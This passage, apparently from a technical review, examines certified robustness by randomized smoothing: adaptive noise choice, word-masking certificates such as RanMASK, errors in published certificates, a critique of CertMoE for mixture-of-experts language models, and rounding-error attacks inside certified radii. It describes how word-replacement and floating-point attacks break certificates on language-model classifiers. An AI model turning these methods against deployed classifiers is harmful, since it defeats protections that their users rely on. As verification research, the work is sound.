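A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Choosing σ separately for each image could help, but this choice is itself a hard selection that an attacker might change. Sun and colleagues certify the choice as well.

1. One network, smoothed with a fixed amount of noise, votes on which σ to use. This vote has a certified radius R_σ.
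2. A classifier smoothed with the chosen σ votes on the class, with a certified radius R_c.
3. The prediction holds for every perturbation smaller than both R_σ and R_c.

This is the two-part certificate from above with a vote in each part. Either part can fail, so their failure probabilities add. Sun and colleagues allow 0.05% for each, or 0.1% in total. They also formalized their proofs in the proof checker Lean. The theorem does not require the same classifier for every σ, so the first network can also act as a router among separately trained experts.

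The table compares this method with classifiers that use the same σ for every image. It gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ2 radii. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier in the last row but not the others.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
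| σ chosen per image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The adaptive method, which chooses σ for each image, certifies some images at every radius, but a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more at each listed radius up to 1.25. ImageNet shows a similar pattern. At radius 1.0, the fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 52.4% of images and the adaptive method 48.0%. At radius 2.0, the fixed σ certifies 0% and the adaptive method 17.0%. The adaptive method is worth considering when one system has to cover a wide range of radii. If only one radius matters, a fixed σ is simpler and may be better. It is also faster, taking 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 23.

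### Smoothing text by masking words

Attackers on text replace whole words, so Gaussian noise does not suit it. RanMASK, introduced by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, instead hides a random share of the words in each copy of the input and takes a majority vote over the predictions. Its certified radius is the number of words an attacker may replace without changing the result of the vote.

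The proof uses the fact that the original and the altered text look identical whenever the mask hides every replaced word. Suppose the text has n words, each copy shows s of them, and the attacker replaces d. The probability that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For a single replaced word, Δ is simply s/n.

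Let p be the winning class's share of the vote on the original text. The attacker can affect only the copies that show a replaced word, so the share after the attack is at least

p − βΔ.

Here β is the probability that a masked copy of the original text receives the winning class, given that the copy leaves unmasked at least one of the positions the attacker will change. If the result is above 1/2, the vote cannot change. Setting β to 1 is always safe because a probability cannot exceed 1. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in a preprint with the same title, attribute that choice to Levine and Feizi, who developed the image method that RanMASK adapts.

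If each copy hides 20% of the words, replacing one word gives Δ = 0.8. With β = 1, even a unanimous vote leaves a guaranteed share of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the method certifies nothing. Using the exact value of β would not help, because p − βΔ would then be the share of copies that hide the replaced word and receive the winning class, which is at most 0.2. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a matching bound for masks that hide each word independently with probability b. When d words are replaced, the guaranteed share is p − (1 − b^d), or zero if this is negative.

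No proof can make a certificate based only on vote counts valid at 20% masking, whether the classifier is a dense network, a mixture of experts or a keyword filter. For example, a classifier might return "negative" if it sees the word "dull" and "positive" otherwise. On a text without that word, all masked copies receive "positive". If an attacker replaces one word with "dull", 80% of the copies show it and the vote changes to "negative".

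The masks must hide more than half the words to protect against one replacement. With independent masking, they must hide more than 87% to protect against five. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) derives the corresponding probability for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. If each node's features are hidden with probability b, the chance of seeing at least one of d attacked nodes is 1 − b^d, which leads to the same limits.

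### Errors in published masking certificates

Zeng and colleagues set β = p in their experiments, rather than β = 1, because their estimates of β averaged very close to p. They estimated β for 200 random sets of positions per text, but an attacker does not choose positions at random.

Suppose the masks hide 60% of the words, and the sentiment of a sentence depends mainly on the word "love". The classifier is right on every copy that shows this word (40% of all copies) and on four fifths of the rest (another 48%), so the vote share p is 0.88. With β = p, the guaranteed share is 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.528, and the method certifies the text against one replacement. But if the attacker replaces "love" with a word that misleads the classifier whenever it is visible, the classifier is right on only 48% of the copies and the vote changes. The correct value of β for this position is 1, which lowers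 the guaranteed share to 0.48, so the method would not certify the text.

The published results contain a second error. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, Zeng and colleagues list a median radius of one word at 20% masking. Even with β = p, this would require 0.2p to exceed 0.5, which is impossible. The error comes from the printed algorithm, which increases the number of replaced words until the condition fails and then returns that number, which is one too many.

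A later comparison is consistent with this explanation. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, reran RanMASK on news articles with 80% masking and found a median radius of two words, whereas Zeng and colleagues list three. *MaskPure* (2024) also uses the approximation β = p and lists a radius of one word at 10% masking, where about 90% of the copies would show the replaced word.

CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them, which also covers attacks that insert or remove words. If it deletes each word with probability b, and the winning class leads the runner-up by at least m in vote share, the certified number of edits is

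log_b((2 − m)/2), rounded down.

This gives five edits when b = 0.9 and m = 0.9, but none when b = 0.2, even for a unanimous vote. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a dense language model, on texts with most of the words deleted. On long satirical and genuine news articles, deleting 95% of the words gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 94.2% without smoothing, and a median radius of eight edits. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, and the median radius was only two edits.

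### CertMoE's argument and method

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CertMoE* that smoothing certificates are unreliable for mixtures of experts because existing methods assume that the network performs the same computation for every input. Changing a word can send tokens to different experts, so the certificate may apply to a different function from the one that runs. They report that over half the tokens in two language models changed experts when the input was perturbed.

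CertMoE therefore certifies the routing before the prediction.

1. In each layer, it counts how many tokens select each expert and keeps the K experts with the highest counts, where K is the number of experts that the router selects per token.
2. It repeats this for many randomly masked copies of the text and records how often each expert is among those K.
3. It forms a pool of the Z experts that appear most often. For Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects 4 of 60 experts per token, the pool contains 12.
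4. It tries to certify that the K most frequent experts for any altered text still belong to this pool.
5. It restricts the network to the pools and certifies the majority vote of the restricted network.

The final radius is the smallest of the radii from the layers and the vote, and the total failure probability is set to 10%. Each test used 100 texts with 20% masking. Wang and colleagues then ran three attacks within the certified radii. The table gives their results on SST-2. "Violated" is the share of certified texts for which an attack changed the vote.

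| Model | RanMASK, certified | RanMASK, violated | CertMoE, certified | CertMoE, violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94% | 33.0% | 64% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% | 39.3% | 44% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94% | 36.2% | 38% | 0% |

On news topics, CertMoE reduced the violation rate from 8–30% to at most 6.5%, though it again certified fewer texts. It helped less in one test with SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill in the masked words before classification. For Qwen1.5-MoE on news topics, the violation rate fell only from 17.9% to 17.3%.

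### Do changing routes invalidate the certificates?

The violations are real, but changes in routing do not explain them. Like a ReLU network, a mixture of experts is a fixed function of its input, even though different inputs activate different parts of it. In the masking proof, whenever the mask hides all the changed words, the original and altered texts produce identical masked copies, which take the same route and receive the same class. The proof would fail only if the output depended on something besides the text, such as other users' tokens taking up an expert's limited capacity.

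The masking rate is a sufficient explanation. With only 20% of the words hidden, no valid certificate based on vote counts exists for any model, so all the certificates in the table are unsound, including those from CertMoE. CertMoE's vote condition requires the winning class to lead by more than 2βΔ. With two classes, a winning class with vote share p leads by 2p − 1. For one replaced word, βΔ is at least p − 0.2, so 2βΔ is at least 2p − 0.4, which is always greater than the lead. The condition can therefore hold only if β is underestimated.

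For the routing step, CertMoE defines β as the larger of two probabilities, one for the original text and one for the altered text. The certifier cannot sample from the altered text because the attacker chooses it. Wang and colleagues still estimate β by sampling, although only β = 1 is safe without further information.

They also did not test a dense model. If a dense model of similar accuracy had a similar violation rate at 20% masking, routing could not be the main cause of the violations. Repeating the experiment with β = 1 and 80% or 90% masking would test the argument more directly. In that setting, certificates for mixtures of experts should fail no more often than the stated failure probability allows.

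CertMoE seems to identify fragile texts. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the attacks broke 31 of RanMASK's 94 certificates but only 4 of CertMoE's 64, leaving 63 and 60 unbroken. CertMoE is therefore a useful filter, but the routing proof may not be the reason. Texts on which both the routing and the vote are stable under masking may just be easier to classify. A fair comparison would be to attack only the 64 texts with the largest lead in RanMASK's vote.

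The experiments with different pool sizes are also evidence against the routing explanation. With pools of 24, 36 and 48 experts, attacks violated 45%, 48% and 41% of the certificates, more than the 33% for plain RanMASK. A larger pool restricts the network less, but a valid proof that routing stays within it would be just as good. At the other extreme, requiring exactly the same K experts certified no texts. The zero violation rate for Phi-3.5-MoE is also uncertain, since 38 texts without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

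### Does CertMoE cover each token's actual route?

CertMoE's containment proof concerns the most frequently used experts, but individual tokens may use others. Suppose a layer routes each of ten tokens to one expert, with six going to A, three to B and one to C. With K = 1, the layer's summary is A alone, and a pool of two might contain A and B. This pool contains the summary but not C, so restricting the network to the pool changes the route of the token that went to C, even on the original text.

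Wang and colleagues assume that the restricted network and the original give the same output whenever containment holds, but this requires every selection by every token to stay inside the pool. In practice, some selections are likely to fall outside it. In Qwen1.5-MoE, a 20-token text involves 80 expert selections per layer, and nothing in the proof limits them to 12 different experts.

CertMoE's final step also equates the single network's prediction with the restricted network's majority vote. The earlier narrow-interval example shows that a network's prediction and its vote can differ. Deploying the restricted vote would not solve the problem, because the pools come from the original text. A system that receives an altered text would compute new pools, which may be different. Dual Randomized Smoothing avoids this problem by certifying that the choice stays the same. CertMoE would need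 a similar proof for the whole pool.

For a text classifier built on a mixture of experts, smoothing the entire model is simpler because the routing needs no certificate. However, it requires β = 1, heavy masking or deletion, and a model that can still classify the text from the remaining words.

### Rounding errors and ties

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. Their attack moves from the input towards the decision boundary until it reaches the edge of the certified region, then searches many neighbouring floating-point values for one that changes the prediction.

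The attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers, on up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and on up to 15% for a neural network certified by a standard verifier. For these figures, Jin and colleagues computed the size of the perturbation in floating-point arithmetic. When they required the exact size to be within the radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

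Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. In some cases the attack still worked with a margin of 0.1. Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every result and always rounds them outwards. The certificate then uses the lower limit of the radius.

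They did not test top-k selection, where rounding can cause larger output errors. A tiny error usually changes a continuous network's output only slightly, but near a tie it can select a different expert and make the output jump. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 represents only multiples of 0.0078 between 1 and 2, so it rounds scores of 1.001 and 1.003 to 1. The tie-breaking rule then decides which expert runs, and that rule may differ between software libraries.

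A two-part certificate can allow for this by reducing the selection gap. If rounding changes each score by at most e, the gap can be wrong by 2e on the original input and by another 2e on the perturbed one. The radius for the selection becomes

(γ − 4e) / (√2 · L).

In the first example, an error of 0.004 per score lowers it from 0.106 to 0.100. The value of e has to cover rounding in the router and all earlier layers. If γ is 4e or less, the certifier can treat all experts near the cutoff as possible selections and certify the network for each. This also covers exact ties, whichever expert the software picks.

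Smoothing does not require a minimum gap, but it requires the network to compute the same function on every run. Some systems round differently depending on which other inputs are in the same batch, and near a tie this can change the selected expert. Fixing the batch size and the order of operations during both certification and deployment removes this variation.
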